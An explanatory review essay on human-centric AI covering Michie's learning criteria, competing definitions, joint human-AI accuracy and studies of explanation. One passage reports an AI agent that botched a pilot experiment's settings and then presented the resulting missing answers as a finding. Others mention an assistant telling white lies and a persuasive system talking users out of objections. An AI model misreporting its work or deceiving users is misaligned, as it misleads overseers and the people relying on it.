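# What human-centric AI requires beyond benchmark performance: explainability, advice-taking, natural communication and self-reflection

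## Human-centric and machine-centric AI

In human-centric AI, often called human-centered AI (HCAI) in the literature, developers design and judge an AI system by how well it works with and for people. In machine-centric AI, they design and judge it by its own score on a task, while people supply data beforehand or receive output afterwards. The same program can do well by one standard and badly by the other.

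Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2025), in *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*, describe a physician whose diabetic patient has hurt a knee. The physician prescribes oral steroids for the pain. Because steroids can raise blood sugar, an AI system suggests that she reconsider.

A developer with machine-centric habits would evaluate this system on thousands of past prescriptions. He would ask specialists to mark the ones that deserved a warning, run the software on all of them and count how often it agreed with the specialists. If next year's version agreed more often, he would consider it a better system, without taking into account the physician or the patient's knee.

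The same software can also be used in a consulting room, where Natarajan and colleagues give the story two continuations. In one, the physician answers that the patient is in acute pain and that relieving it matters more. In the other, the patient had never mentioned the diabetes, and the physician changes the prescription. The warning is equally correct in both cases, but its usefulness to her also depends on things that a count of correct warnings does not measure. These include whether she can find out what the warning is based on, whether the system indicates how reliable the warning is likely to be, and whether she can tell the system in plain words that her clinic accepts a short course of steroids if someone monitors the patient's blood sugar, so that it stops raising the same alarm for later patients.

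The software in such a case is usually a learned model, a program whose behaviour comes from numbers that a training procedure adjusted on examples, rather than from rules that a programmer wrote, as in older software. A language model is a learned model that developers train on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and then train further to answer questions and follow instructions. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models. Many recent language models produce intermediate text before the answer, called written reasoning or chain of thought, which may or may not reflect how the model produced the answer.

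A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare systems. The marked prescriptions would be one. People do much of the work before a system can be scored. King (2026) notes in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* that, for predictive models in science, humans generally define the problem, fix the form of the inputs and outputs, select the training data and specify the measure of success.

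### Michie's three criteria

The view that machine learning should do more than predict well dates back to at least 1988, when Donald Michie, a British pioneer of AI, proposed three criteria for it. *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) explains that a system meets the weak criterion if its predictions improve with more data. It meets the strong criterion if it also expresses what it has learned in symbolic form, such as rules that a person could read. To meet the ultra-strong criterion, it must also teach those rules to a person, who must then do better at the task than someone who studied the training data alone.

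The ultra-strong criterion moves the measurement from the machine to the human. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, write it as a difference:

E = τ_ex − τ_h

Here τ_h is the average score of people who studied examples on their own, and τ_ex is the average score of a comparable group who studied the machine's explanation. The machine counts as an ultra-strong learner only if E is above zero by more than chance would produce.

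The field nevertheless came to judge systems by accuracy because, according to Muggleton and colleagues, accuracy was easy to measure and comprehensibility was not. Definitions of machine learning in the 1990s therefore tended to keep only accuracy. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, even AlphaGo, the program that beat leading human players at Go, meets only the weak criterion. Language models readily produce readable reasons, but the strong criterion concerns the hypothesis the learner actually uses, and fluent text does not prove what that is.

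Muggleton and colleagues also ran what they describe as the first demonstration of ultra-strong learning. They disguised the relation "grandparent of" as a made-up chemistry problem and gave it to 43 cognitive science students. Of the 22 students who had to work out the rule from examples, one succeeded. The other 21 averaged 1.76 on a comprehension test, which rose to 5.24 after they were shown the rule that a learning program had found. A separate group who saw the rule straight away scored 4.33, which was not significantly different. The result is clean, but the problem was small and the students already knew Prolog, the programming language of the rules.

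Explanations do not always help, though. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai et al., 2020), a study using simple two-person games, found that a machine's theory helped people learn if it stayed within certain cognitive limits, but left them worse off than unaided learners if it did not. In the 2025 experiment by Ai and colleagues, language models wrote the explanations. Participants had to pick the most informative test for finding a fault in an electrical circuit, and the researchers then checked whether the skill carried over to blocked water pipes and to searching an ordered list. Among the 144 people in the analysis, those given machine-written explanations did no better in any of the three domains than those who taught themselves.

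Three language-model judges, two of which had also written explanations for the study, had rated explanations produced in this way above the hand-made templates of earlier studies. Short explanations by human experts did help people who started out strong, but that finding comes from an exploratory subgroup analysis. The groups were small (40, 62 and 42 people), so the study could have missed a modest benefit, and the models, including DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are no longer current. The mismatch between the judges' ratings and the learners' results is the more lasting warning, because a developer who relied on the ratings alone would have reported a success.

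### Who holds the decision

Michie's criteria concern what a person learns and leave open who acts on it. Natarajan and colleagues distinguish systems by who makes the decisions. They compare the physician's assistant with a system that recommends videos. People may correct the recommender when it shows something inappropriate, and malicious people may feed it bad corrections, but the software weighs their input and decides what to show. Natarajan and colleagues call this human-in-the-loop. In the clinic, the physician decides. She would treat patients even without the software, which can at most make her quicker or better at it. They call this AI-in-the-loop and argue that many systems now labeled human-in-the-loop belong in this category.

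Developers of the recommender must ask whether the people correcting it are credible. With the physician's assistant, the physician has to decide whether to trust the system, so it must be open to inspection. Her confirmation bias also matters, because she is unlikely to trust software that contradicts her expectations. Accuracy and similar measures suit the recommender, but the assistant has to be evaluated by what it adds to a task the physician already performs, using outcomes such as patients' health. Natarajan and colleagues consider ablation studies, in which researchers remove one component and see what changes, useful for human-in-the-loop systems and essential for AI-in-the-loop ones.

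The same profession can include some tasks suited to automation and others suited to collaboration between people and AI. Natarajan and colleagues would automate the early detection of Alzheimer's disease from scans but leave the treatment plan to the physician. Similarly, they would automate the grading of assignments but leave curriculum changes to teachers. They say the two arrangements are usually nested, because a field that needs human judgement overall contains narrower tasks defined well enough to automate. In medicine, for example, they would automate the identification of drug interactions but keep general diagnosis collaborative. The steroid warning has elements of both. Checking one drug against one condition is a narrow problem that a benchmark can score, but the warning is also an intervention in someone's treatment, which involves much more than that check.

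They add that foundation models (large models, including language models, that developers train once and use for many tasks) fit more easily into the human-in-the-loop arrangement, with the user giving the text a thumbs up or down. They expect such models to stay reactive without some understanding of the user's goals, beliefs and uncertainties.

### Definitions that compete

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, defines human-centered AI by the control it gives users. In his essay *Human-Centered AI* in Issues in Science and Technology, he recalls a 1997 debate with Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab. Maes foresaw software agents that take the initiative based on knowledge of the user's interests, while Shneiderman wanted software that users understand and steer. According to the overview *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026), engineers had commonly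 treated automation and human control as opposite ends of one scale, so that more of one meant less of the other. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, Shneiderman (2020) put them on separate axes and asked designers to aim for plenty of both. A digital camera, for example, contains a lot of AI but still lets users take the pictures they want.

His essay also includes the slogan "Humans in the group; computers in the loop", and he insists that designers should think of future systems as "supertools", not as teammates and partners. Xu (2025), in *Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction (HC-HAII)*, takes the worry seriously but keeps the idea of collaboration, provided that people keep leadership and the final decision.

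In his presidential address to the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, published as *Challenges of Human-Aware AI Systems* (2019), Subbarao Kambhampati calls for "human-aware" systems that are autonomous, goal-directed and able to collaborate with people as teammates. Early AI, he remarks, instead required humans to be "AI-aware" and fill in for whatever the machine could not do. For a system to be human-aware, he argues, it must keep a model of the person's goals and abilities, and another of what the person believes about the system.

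Kambhampati gives the example of a robot searching a disaster site while a human commander follows remotely with the same map. The robot has a model of the task, M, and the commander has a belief about what that model is, M_h. When debris blocks the shortest path, M changes but M_h does not. The robot can clear the debris and go the way the commander expects, which takes more effort, or it can take the route that is now best and explain why. In his account, an explanation is the smallest set of changes to M_h that makes the robot's plan look sensible to the commander. Here the robot only needs to say that the shortest path is blocked. Kambhampati admits that a system that can move a person's beliefs towards its real model can also move them towards a false one, and he discusses an assistant that tells white lies to make its owner eat healthily.

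In *On some foundational aspects of human centered Artificial Intelligence*, Serafini, Barbosa and colleagues (2021) argue that the term has no clear definition and try to define it in a way that connects European ethics guidelines with engineering. Their human-centered agent works with people rather than against them, pursues goals that do not harm them, and is never fully autonomous, since people must always be able to intervene. Its five components are observations, requirements, actions, explanations and internal models. The agent's actions must also directly matter to the people around it. A system that decides on mortgages therefore qualifies, but one that steers a satellite does not, even if its actions indirectly affect television viewers.

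They require an explanation to be intelligible, understandable and acceptable to its recipient. But they also accept that an explanation can be independent of how the agent reached its decision, especially when a neural network made it. An explanation could therefore satisfy the physician without being faithful, that is, without stating what produced the warning.

Dietz, Kakas and Michael (2022) give the longest list, in *Argumentation*. They want AI systems to act as expert companions or peers, and propose argumentation as the logical foundation for such systems. The table paraphrases their eight characteristics, and its right-hand column matches each to the nearest of four requirements that recur in this literature: explainability, advice-taking, natural communication and self-reflection.

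| Characteristic in Dietz and colleagues | What it involves | Nearest requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | People take part in design, development and deployment | Advice-taking, in part |
| Human-friendly behaviour | Interaction in human-like ways | Natural communication |
| Cognitive compatibility | A fit with how different groups of users think | Explainability |
| Synergistic accountability | People can get explanations, contest them and debate them | Explainability and advice-taking |
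| Embodiment | A place in people's physical, mental and emotional surroundings | None |
| Body-mind-like model | Sensing, recognising, thinking and acting | None |
| Developmental nature | Continuous learning from experience | Advice-taking, in part |
| Social integration | Transparent membership of human society | None |

Above all eight they place adherence to human moral values. (Their "human in the loop" is a virtue, and does not carry the narrower meaning that Natarajan and colleagues give the phrase.)

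Dietz and colleagues also question the search for optimal answers in conventional computing. In their view, an optimal answer often breaks down completely when new information arrives. The physician's remark about acute pain is an example of such information. They prefer "satisficing" answers, which strike an acceptable balance between several criteria, tolerate uncertainty and adapt when they turn out to be wrong. They quote Alan Turing from 1947: "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent." Turing's remark implies that error is compatible with intelligence, but not that a fallible system is preferable. Their case is strongest when the person knows something that the machine does not. When a task has a best answer that stays best, such as the shortest route through a fixed network, there is little reason to settle for less.

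### The four requirements

In one sentence each, the requirements are these.

- Explainability: the system can answer a why-question about its decision in terms that the person asking can follow, and the answer is faithful.
- Advice-taking: a person can give the system a general statement that changes how it decides later cases, an aim that goes back to John McCarthy's "advice taker" of 1959.
- Natural communication: the person can do all this in ordinary language, with a system that keeps track of what both sides know and accept.
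- Self-reflection: the system monitors its own decision-making and uses what it finds to change course, for instance by checking again or handing the case over.

This is one synthesis among several, and each of the researchers above would change it. Shneiderman would put control first, and he thinks it better to prevent the need for explanations than to supply them, by using visual displays that show users where they are in a process. Serafini and colleagues would add the right to interrupt. Self-reflection has no row of its own in the table, although Dietz and colleagues want systems to improve by using the cases where their solutions failed. All four requirements concern an exchange between a system and the person who has to act on its output, so they suit AI-in-the-loop work and are less pressing for a video recommender.

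### Is the label empty?

In *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?*, Guest (2025), a cognitive scientist at Radboud University, argues that the label is misleading because AI cannot be anything other than human-centred. She defines AI as any relationship in which an artefact appears to take over some human cognitive labour. This includes the abacus and even the alarm clock, which replaced the "knocker-uppers" who once woke British workers. Human thinking is present in every such relationship but often hidden, as with the low-paid workers who refine a chatbot's output.

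She also shows that the label covers a wide range of ideas. IBM's researchers emphasise augmenting human abilities, while the European Union emphasises fundamental rights and dignity. She finds four themes in the field: supporting human skills without displacing them, building in values such as transparency, taking human performance as a benchmark, and studying machines with the methods of psychology. These themes do not fit together well. A program that matches radiologists on a test set is human-centred under the third theme, but it is also machine-centric in the way Natarajan and colleagues object to.

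Instead of using the label, she asks what each relationship does to people. It may enhance their cognitive labour, replace it harmlessly, or displace it and leave them less skilled. A calculator displaces skill in a child who has not yet learned to add, but does an adult little harm. She classes essay-writing language models, image generators and companion chatbots all as displacement.

A defender can grant the first argument and keep the term, because "centred" can mean either that a system depends on people or that its developers judge it by what happens to them. Guest is right that every AI system depends on human cognition, but a recommender that depends on human labour at every step can still have clicks as its only measure. Guest herself makes a human-centric judgement when she sorts technologies by their effect on skill, and she asks the field to act when displacement takes place.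 The remedy for vagueness is to state requirements that a system can fail. Michie stated such requirements, and the language-model explanations of 2025 did not meet them.

Two of her conclusions go further than her arguments support. The calculator example shows that the same device can harm one user and not another, which counts against a single verdict on language models for all their uses. She also wants the field to stop treating benchmarks as meaningful, because a match with human behaviour cannot establish human-like cognition. That is a fair objection to claims about a machine's mind, but a hospital choosing between two programs still needs to know which one misses fewer dangerous prescriptions.

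Her point about displacement is harder to answer because none of the four requirements covers it. A system could meet all four, and after five years the physician might still no longer be able to spot the steroid problem by herself. Michie's ultra-strong criterion comes closest to detecting that loss, because it tests what the person can do once the explanation is no longer available.

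## What a benchmark score leaves out

The case for asking more of an AI system than a good benchmark score runs as follows.

1. A benchmark measures the system alone.
2. Many systems exist to help people do or decide something.
3. How well that goes depends on what people do with the output.
4. The benchmark score therefore does not fix the result.

Accuracy may still matter a great deal, and the argument does not show that explainability, advice-taking, natural communication and self-reflection are what a high-scoring system lacks. A hospital could accept all four steps of the argument and decide to train its physicians better instead.

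### What the score measures

Most benchmarks test the system alone, and even then the score can be a poor guide to its abilities. A test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is meant to measure. An exam in "medical reasoning" lacks it if candidates can pass by recognising old questions. For *Measuring What Matters* (2025), a review led from the Oxford Internet Institute, 29 experts examined 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. They found recurring weaknesses in how designers define abilities, choose tasks and score answers. Adam Mahdi, one of the researchers, summed up the review in a University of Oxford press release (2026): "many evaluations fail to measure what they claim to measure". Only 16% of the benchmarks included uncertainty estimates or statistical tests for comparing models, so some published gaps between models may be noise.

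Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, ran into the same problem when it tried to hand its own work to AI. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) give three reasons why benchmarks overstate what models can do. Designers often calibrate them against earlier models rather than people, they favour tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train their models for the test. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch therefore tested six models on 11 tasks from its own work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. The graders used the standards Epoch applies to its employees, and a score of 100% meant that Epoch could safely hand the task over. The two highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

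One failure that would have been easy to miss occurred in a pilot experiment on other models. GPT-6 Astra, which ran the experiment, set their text limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then reported the missing answers as a key finding about what those models could do.

Hong (2026) reported the next round in November, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*. Again, none of six models met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results, but on Epoch's own work GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points more. Both models worked alone, so differences in users' skill can't explain the gap. The tasks come from one small organisation whose staff graded the work by their own standards. Another employer might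 rank the two models differently, which would be one more reason for employers not to choose by the index.

### Who uses the output

The second step assumes that people use these systems to help them, which is true of less work than it was a year ago. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the Remote Labor Index measures how often an AI agent, working alone, completes a real freelance project at least as well as a paid professional did. The Decoder reports that the index covers 240 projects worth $144,000, and that the best result rose from 2.5% to 16.1% in eight months. Anthropic's Fable 5 achieved the higher result, and the company has since released stronger models. For projects that an agent completes to this standard, the client only needs to place the order. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from its tests because Fable 5.1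 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and its staff now partly automate that step.

Someone still has to find and fix the errors in the other projects. Hong and colleagues make this point about their 65%, noting that a person who had handed in any of that work would have had it sent back. The argument from joint performance applies to work like this, which is useful but needs a human judge.

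### A score for the pair

Suppose a hospital tries two versions of the software that warns physicians about steroids, each on 1,000 prescriptions. (The numbers are invented.) Version A is right about whether to warn in 900 cases. The physicians accept 855 of these answers and wrongly overrule the other 45. They also catch 30 of the 100 wrong answers. The final decision is therefore right 885 times, 15 fewer than if the physicians had always followed the software.

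Version B gives the right answer only 850 times, so it would score five points lower than Version A on a benchmark. But it shows the physicians where each warning comes from, and they overrule only 17 of its right answers and catch 90 of its 150 wrong ones. The final decision is right 923 times.

In general, let p be the system's accuracy, a the chance that the user keeps a right answer, and r the chance that the user repairs a wrong one. Then

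joint accuracy = p·a + (1 − p)·r

| Case | p | a | r | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.885 |
| Version B | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.923 |
| Version A, physicians accept everything | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.900 |
| Version A, physicians ignore it and are right 75% of the time | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.750 |
| Version C, almost always right | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.976 |

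The formula is true by definition, since every final answer began as a right or a wrong one from the system. The open questions are how large a and r are, and whether they change with p. If they stay the same, a better benchmark score helps, because each extra point of p adds a − r points to the pair's score, which for Version A is 0.65 of a point. If physicians check less carefully as they come to trust the software, the gain may be smaller.

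The pair beats the system alone only when the physicians repair more answers than they spoil, that is, when (1 − p)·r is greater than p·(1 − a). At 90% accuracy, the system gives nine right answers for every wrong one, so the physicians must repair wrong answers at more than nine times the rate at which they spoil right ones. With Version A, their repair rate is only six times their spoiling rate (30% against 5%).

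An experiment with real participants shows how much a and r can vary. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes the experiment, by Cabrera and colleagues, in which the AI was right 73% of the time on two different tasks, with the same interface and participant pool. People spotting fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI. People identifying birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI.

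The AI would have scored 73% on a benchmark in both tasks. The formula sets limits on what participants did with its answers. In the bird task, they must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors, even if they never overruled a right answer. In the hotel task, they must have overruled at least 5% of its right answers, even if they corrected no errors. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine.

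### When the user holds the information

A benchmark gives the system the whole problem, but in a conversation it gets only what the user types, so p can fall before the user has kept or repaired anything. Bean, Payne and colleagues measured this drop in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Nature Medicine, 2026). They recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave each one or two of ten medical scenarios, such as a student who gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. Participants chose a course of action on a five-point scale, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they suspected. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each scenario, and four others had drawn up the lists of relevant conditions.

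The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four groups. Three groups consulted a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

When the models received the full scenarios directly, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. Participants who consulted the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course in fewer than 44.2%. They chose the right course no more often than the control group, whose odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as theirs.

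In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of cases, depending on the model. Bean and colleagues also read 30 conversations closely and found that in 16 of them the user's first message left out information the model needed. In seven of those 16, the user mentioned further symptoms later.

The second loss came after the model had answered. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these suggestions were correct. Of the conditions users put in their final answers, 38.7% were correct, which is only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. Users also had to deal with inconsistent advice. Two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

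Existing tests would not have predicted this. Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark built from medical licensing exams. The models' scores were largely uncorrelated with participants' results, and in several cases a model scored above 80% where participants scored below 20%. The researchers also ran 300 simulated conversations in which language models replaced the participants as patients. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people did. The difficulty of a scenario for simulated patients did not predict its difficulty for people when naming conditions, and only weakly predicted it when choosing a course of action.

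The study has two limits. The participants were acting out a story and had no real pain or fear to report, and the data come from autumn 2024, so the models are old. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks, but consider it unclear whether people who use them will do better. More medical knowledge would help with some of the bad suggestions, but the system would still have to ask about symptoms the user hadn't mentioned, as a doctor does when taking a history.

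### The wider record

Vaccaro and colleagues screened 5,126 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023 to find out how well people and AI generally perform together. They kept the 74 that reported results for people alone, AI alone and the two together, which gave them 106 experiments and 370 comparisons. They expressed differences as Hedges' g, which measures the gap between two conditions in standard deviations, so that results on different tasks can be compared.

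People with AI did better than people alone by a fairly large margin (g = 0.64), which Vaccaro and colleagues call human augmentation. But the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), so on average there was no synergy. The loss was slightly larger when people had to choose between set options (−0.27). When they had to create something, such as a text or an image, the average was positive (0.19) but too uncertain to count as a gain. Results varied enormously between experiments, and the averages are a poor guide to any particular system.

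Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference in how well human-AI pairs performed when the AI explained its answers or when it stated its confidence. They suggest that researchers pay less attention to both. If explanations do not raise a or r, then the gap described in the argument from joint performance is real, but explainability, the first of the four requirements, does not fill it.

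*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examines the same 74 papers to see what participants could have learned. In a typical study, participants worked through 30 cases in one session, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions with such feedback. When participants got explanations but no feedback, the human–AI pair did clearly worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). When they got both, the estimate was positive (g = 0.30), but its interval, from −0.18 to 0.48, includes zero.

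That makes sense if people must learn to read explanations. A physician who sees, week after week, which warnings were justified can learn which of the software's reasons to take seriously. But no study in the set varied feedback experimentally, and the papers with feedback may differ in other ways, so Berger and colleagues call for experiments that vary it. Controlled studies of whether explanations reduce overreliance, the acceptance of wrong output, also have complications.

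The most encouraging large result comes from a randomised trial of breast cancer screening in about 106,000 women in Sweden, which Gommers and colleagues (2026) report in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...*. In ordinary screening there, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI-supported group, software scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read the lower-risk images and two read the high-risk ones. Radiologists with AI detected 80.5% of the cancers at screening, against 73.8% without it, and raised no more false alarms. Interim results had shown that AI support cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%, according to a January 2026 report by ecancer, a medical news site.

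Cancers that surfaced between screenings, which include those that screening missed, were 12% less common in the AI-supported group, but the difference could be due to chance. No group had its mammograms read by software alone, so although the trial shows augmentation, as the meta-analysis does on average, it cannot show whether the radiologists improved on the software. A health service deciding whether to change its screening programme most needs the comparison with current practice. The trial also tested a whole way of working, including who reads which image, which a score for the software could not have done.

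### When people make the result worse

An opponent of human-centric AI can use the same formula to reach the opposite conclusion, that physicians should leave the software alone when it is as accurate as version C in the table. Version C is right 99% of the time, and physicians who keep 98% of its right answers and correct 60% of its wrong ones lower the accuracy to 97.6%. Even if they corrected every error, they would have to overrule fewer than one in 99 of its right answers to improve on the software's accuracy, and hardly anyone is that disciplined.

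The evidence supports the view that adding a person can make a capable AI's decisions worse. Vaccaro and colleagues found that pairing the two considerably worsened performance when the AI alone outperformed the person alone (g = −0.54), but improved it when the person was better (g = 0.46). Bean and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and did worse than the AI alone either way. They cite another in which physicians with a language model diagnosed only marginally better than physicians without one, and both did worse than the model alone. The meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues stops in mid-2023, and AI systems have improved greatly since then, so the share of tasks on which a person worsens the result has presumably grown. On this view, effort spent on explanations and dialogue leads to worse decisions.

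The objection is right for tasks where the system receives all the relevant information, people agree on what counts as a correct answer, and the answer takes effect without anyone having to interpret it. Natarajan and colleagues would automate several such tasks, including route planning and forecasting shipping costs. They would leave driving in dense city traffic to people with AI assistance, yet driverless taxis already carry passengers in several American cities. Any list of tasks that need a human will shrink as p rises.

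Outside such tasks the objection is weaker, first because the system may not be able to work alone. In the medical-advice study the models scored 94.9% because the researchers typed in a complete case written by doctors. A patient at home can't get that result by leaving the work to the model, because the model gets the symptoms only from the patient. However much medical knowledge it has, a system for that setting must be good at getting information from people and giving it back in a form they can use.

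The second is that the experiments measured quality by whatever outcome the researchers had chosen. Vaccaro and colleagues qualify their own conclusion in this way. If scoring were based only on blood sugar, the physician who overrules the steroid warning because her patient is in acute pain would be marked as changing a right answer to a wrong one. Defenders of human involvement should use this argument cautiously, since anyone can excuse a bad decision by citing something nobody measured. But it is a reason to score the patient's outcome rather than agreement with a label.

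The losses also come mostly from one arrangement. In more than 95% of the human-AI combinations in the meta-analysis, the AI gave its input and the person then made the final decision on the same question. Only three experiments assigned different parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance. Their average effect was positive (0.22) but far from significant, so they are weak evidence for dividing the work. The Swedish trial divided it by using the software's score to set how many radiologists looked at an image.

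### Benchmarks with people in them

Someone can accept everything so far and still object to the phrase "beyond benchmark performance", because a benchmark's tasks can include people. Joint accuracy is a score, and so is the difference E that Ai and colleagues used to test Michie's ultra-strong criterion. If any of the four requirements is clear enough for a system to fail it, researchers can build a benchmark for it, and if it isn't, developers can ignore it.

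In *AI Should Not Be an Imitation Game* (2025), Andreas Haupt and Erik Brynjolfsson propose "centaur evaluations", in which people and AI solve tasks together and are scored on the joint result. In chess, a centaur is a human playing with a computer's help. Haupt and Brynjolfsson argue that current tests push developers towards replacing people because the tests mostly leave people out. If developers competed on joint results instead, systems that users could understand and steer would score better, and nobody would have to define a good explanation beforehand.

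Researchers already score some of the requirements separately. *MentalHospital* (2026), a virtual environment for psychiatric interviews, compared 12 language models with 8 experts and 14 trainees. On five objective measures of clinical competence, the trainees beat the strongest medical model by an average of 27 percentage points, and the experts beat it by 37. The experts also scored higher on professionalism, at 4.25 against 3.72 for the best model. The models expressed more empathy, scoring 2.16 against the experts' 1.22. A multiple-choice exam would not have shown these differences in manner. Real patients may not fare as these scores suggest, since the simulated patients in the medical-advice study predicted the real ones badly.

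Another proposal is to score systems by how closely they resemble people. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) distinguish human-level AI, which matches people's accuracy, from human-like AI, which also shares their doubts, disagreements and typical mistakes. They took 30 items from each of nine benchmarks on topics such as irony, moral judgement and social support, and asked 117 people to answer them. On average, people agreed with the official answer 69.7% of the time. On the social-support benchmark they agreed 45% of the time, which is below chance. For instance, the official label for the sentence "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" was "unsupportive", but people gave it an average of 69 on a scale where 100 meant definitely supportive.

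Ying and colleagues therefore argue that benchmarks of human-like ability should take their answers from real people and record the spread of opinion as well as the majority view. They do not extend this to theorem proving or protein structures, where there is a right answer and copying human errors would do harm. For questions of taste and morals, the proposal fixes a flaw in existing benchmarks.

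Human-likeness is a more doubtful measure of how well a system works with people. Ying and colleagues argue that people can more easily predict a partner who thinks as they do. Predictable errors are easier to watch for, which should raise r. But users are least likely to notice a system's mistakes when they would make the same ones, and that lowers r. In the bird experiment, the pair reached 90% only because participants were right in many of the cases the AI got wrong.

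People can be part of a benchmark, as the objection says, so "beyond benchmark performance" is best read as "beyond the performance of the system alone". But a score for a person and a system together is harder to obtain and applies less widely. It depends on the users, the interface and how much practice the users have had, so a hospital with different physicians cannot simply adopt it. Such testing is also slow. Bean and colleagues needed 1,298 people to test three models, which were out of date when the results appeared. Developers who release a new model every few months will be tempted to use simulated users instead, which the researchers found to be a poor substitute.

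If a developer measures how often users accept a system's answer, or how satisfied they are with it, a persuasive system can raise its score by talking users out of their objections. At the extreme, users accept every answer, right or wrong (a = 1 and r = 0), and the pair does exactly as well as the system alone. To detect this, evaluators have to check the final decisions against an independent standard and compare the results with those of people alone and the system alone. Berger and colleagues also ask researchers to publish their data case by case, because a session average hides whether users were getting better at telling the system's right answers from its wrong ones.

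## What makes a decision understandable to a person

An explanation is an answer to a why-question. Miller (2017) takes this definition from philosophy in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, which draws on more than 250 publications about how people explain things to each other. He adds that an explanation is always for someone, so a good answer depends on what that person already believes.

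Suppose Marta applies for a loan and the bank's software turns her down. (Marta, the bank and the numbers are fictional.) The software computes

score = income − 2 × debt + 3 × years in current job

with income and debt in thousands of euros. Applicants need at least 30 points.

| | Income | Debt | Years in current job | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marta | 40 | 8 | 1 | 27 |
| Luca, her brother | 36 | 4 | 1 | 31 |
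| Average applicant | 38 | 5 | 6 | 46 |

If the bank published this formula, the software would be transparent, because anyone could inspect how it works. Miller defines interpretability as the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision. This formula is easy to interpret because Marta could check its three terms by hand. A published formula with 4,000 terms would be just as transparent, but she would learn nothing from it. With either formula, she would have to work out the reason herself, whereas the bank explains its decision when it tells her that she owes €8,000 and has been in her job for only a year.

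A justification shows that a decision is good, whether or not it describes how anyone reached it. The bank might tell Marta that people who have just changed jobs often fall behind on repayments, which could be true even if the software had never looked at her job. Persuasion only aims to make her accept the result. Telling her "We want to protect you from borrowing too much" might satisfy her without helping her understand the decision.

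Miller notes that if a system is meant to win people's trust, a convincing explanation could matter more than the true cause. In *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, Mueller, Veinott and colleagues (2021) say that a good explanation should also make people distrust a system where it deserves distrust. They warn that people overestimate how well they understand complex systems, so more explanatory material may increase trust without increasing understanding. This is why explainability requires answers to be faithful as well as clear.

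An explanation can accurately describe how a system reached its decision and still not give the person what they need. *Combining Human-centred Explainability and Explainable AI* (Koch and Fortes Rey, 2025) gives the example of an online shop that suggests a product to a customer. Telling her that the suggestion was based on her past purchases doesn't help her decide whether to buy the product, but showing her how it fits with things she already owns does.

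### Why this and not that

Miller found that people usually want to know why one thing happened rather than something else they had expected. Researchers call the event the fact and the expected alternative the foil. If Marta wants to know why the bank turned her down when it would approve a typical applicant, the main reason is her short time in her job. If she wants to know why it approved Luca but not her, that reason doesn't help, because he has been in his job for just as long and earns less. The bank approved him because he owes half as much as she does.

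A contrast also makes a decision easier to explain. Miller imagines a program that sorts pictures of spiders, beetles, bees and flies. To explain why it labelled a picture "spider" rather than "beetle", the program can cite the eight legs and leave out the eyes, wings and sting.

People rarely expect a complete list of causes, and usually settle on one or two. Statistics alone seldom satisfy them. If the bank told Marta that it refuses 70% of people like her, she would still ask why. Miller complains that much work on explainable AI (XAI) stops once it has extracted the causes of a decision, which is often the easiest part.

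Philosophers disagree about whether every why-question has a foil. According to Miller, Van Bouwel and Weber argue that people sometimes ask out of curiosity and want the whole chain of causes. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) cites Ruben, another doubter, but still describes contrastive explanations as promising for AI because they are simpler to produce than a full account of a model. Designers can use them without settling the dispute.

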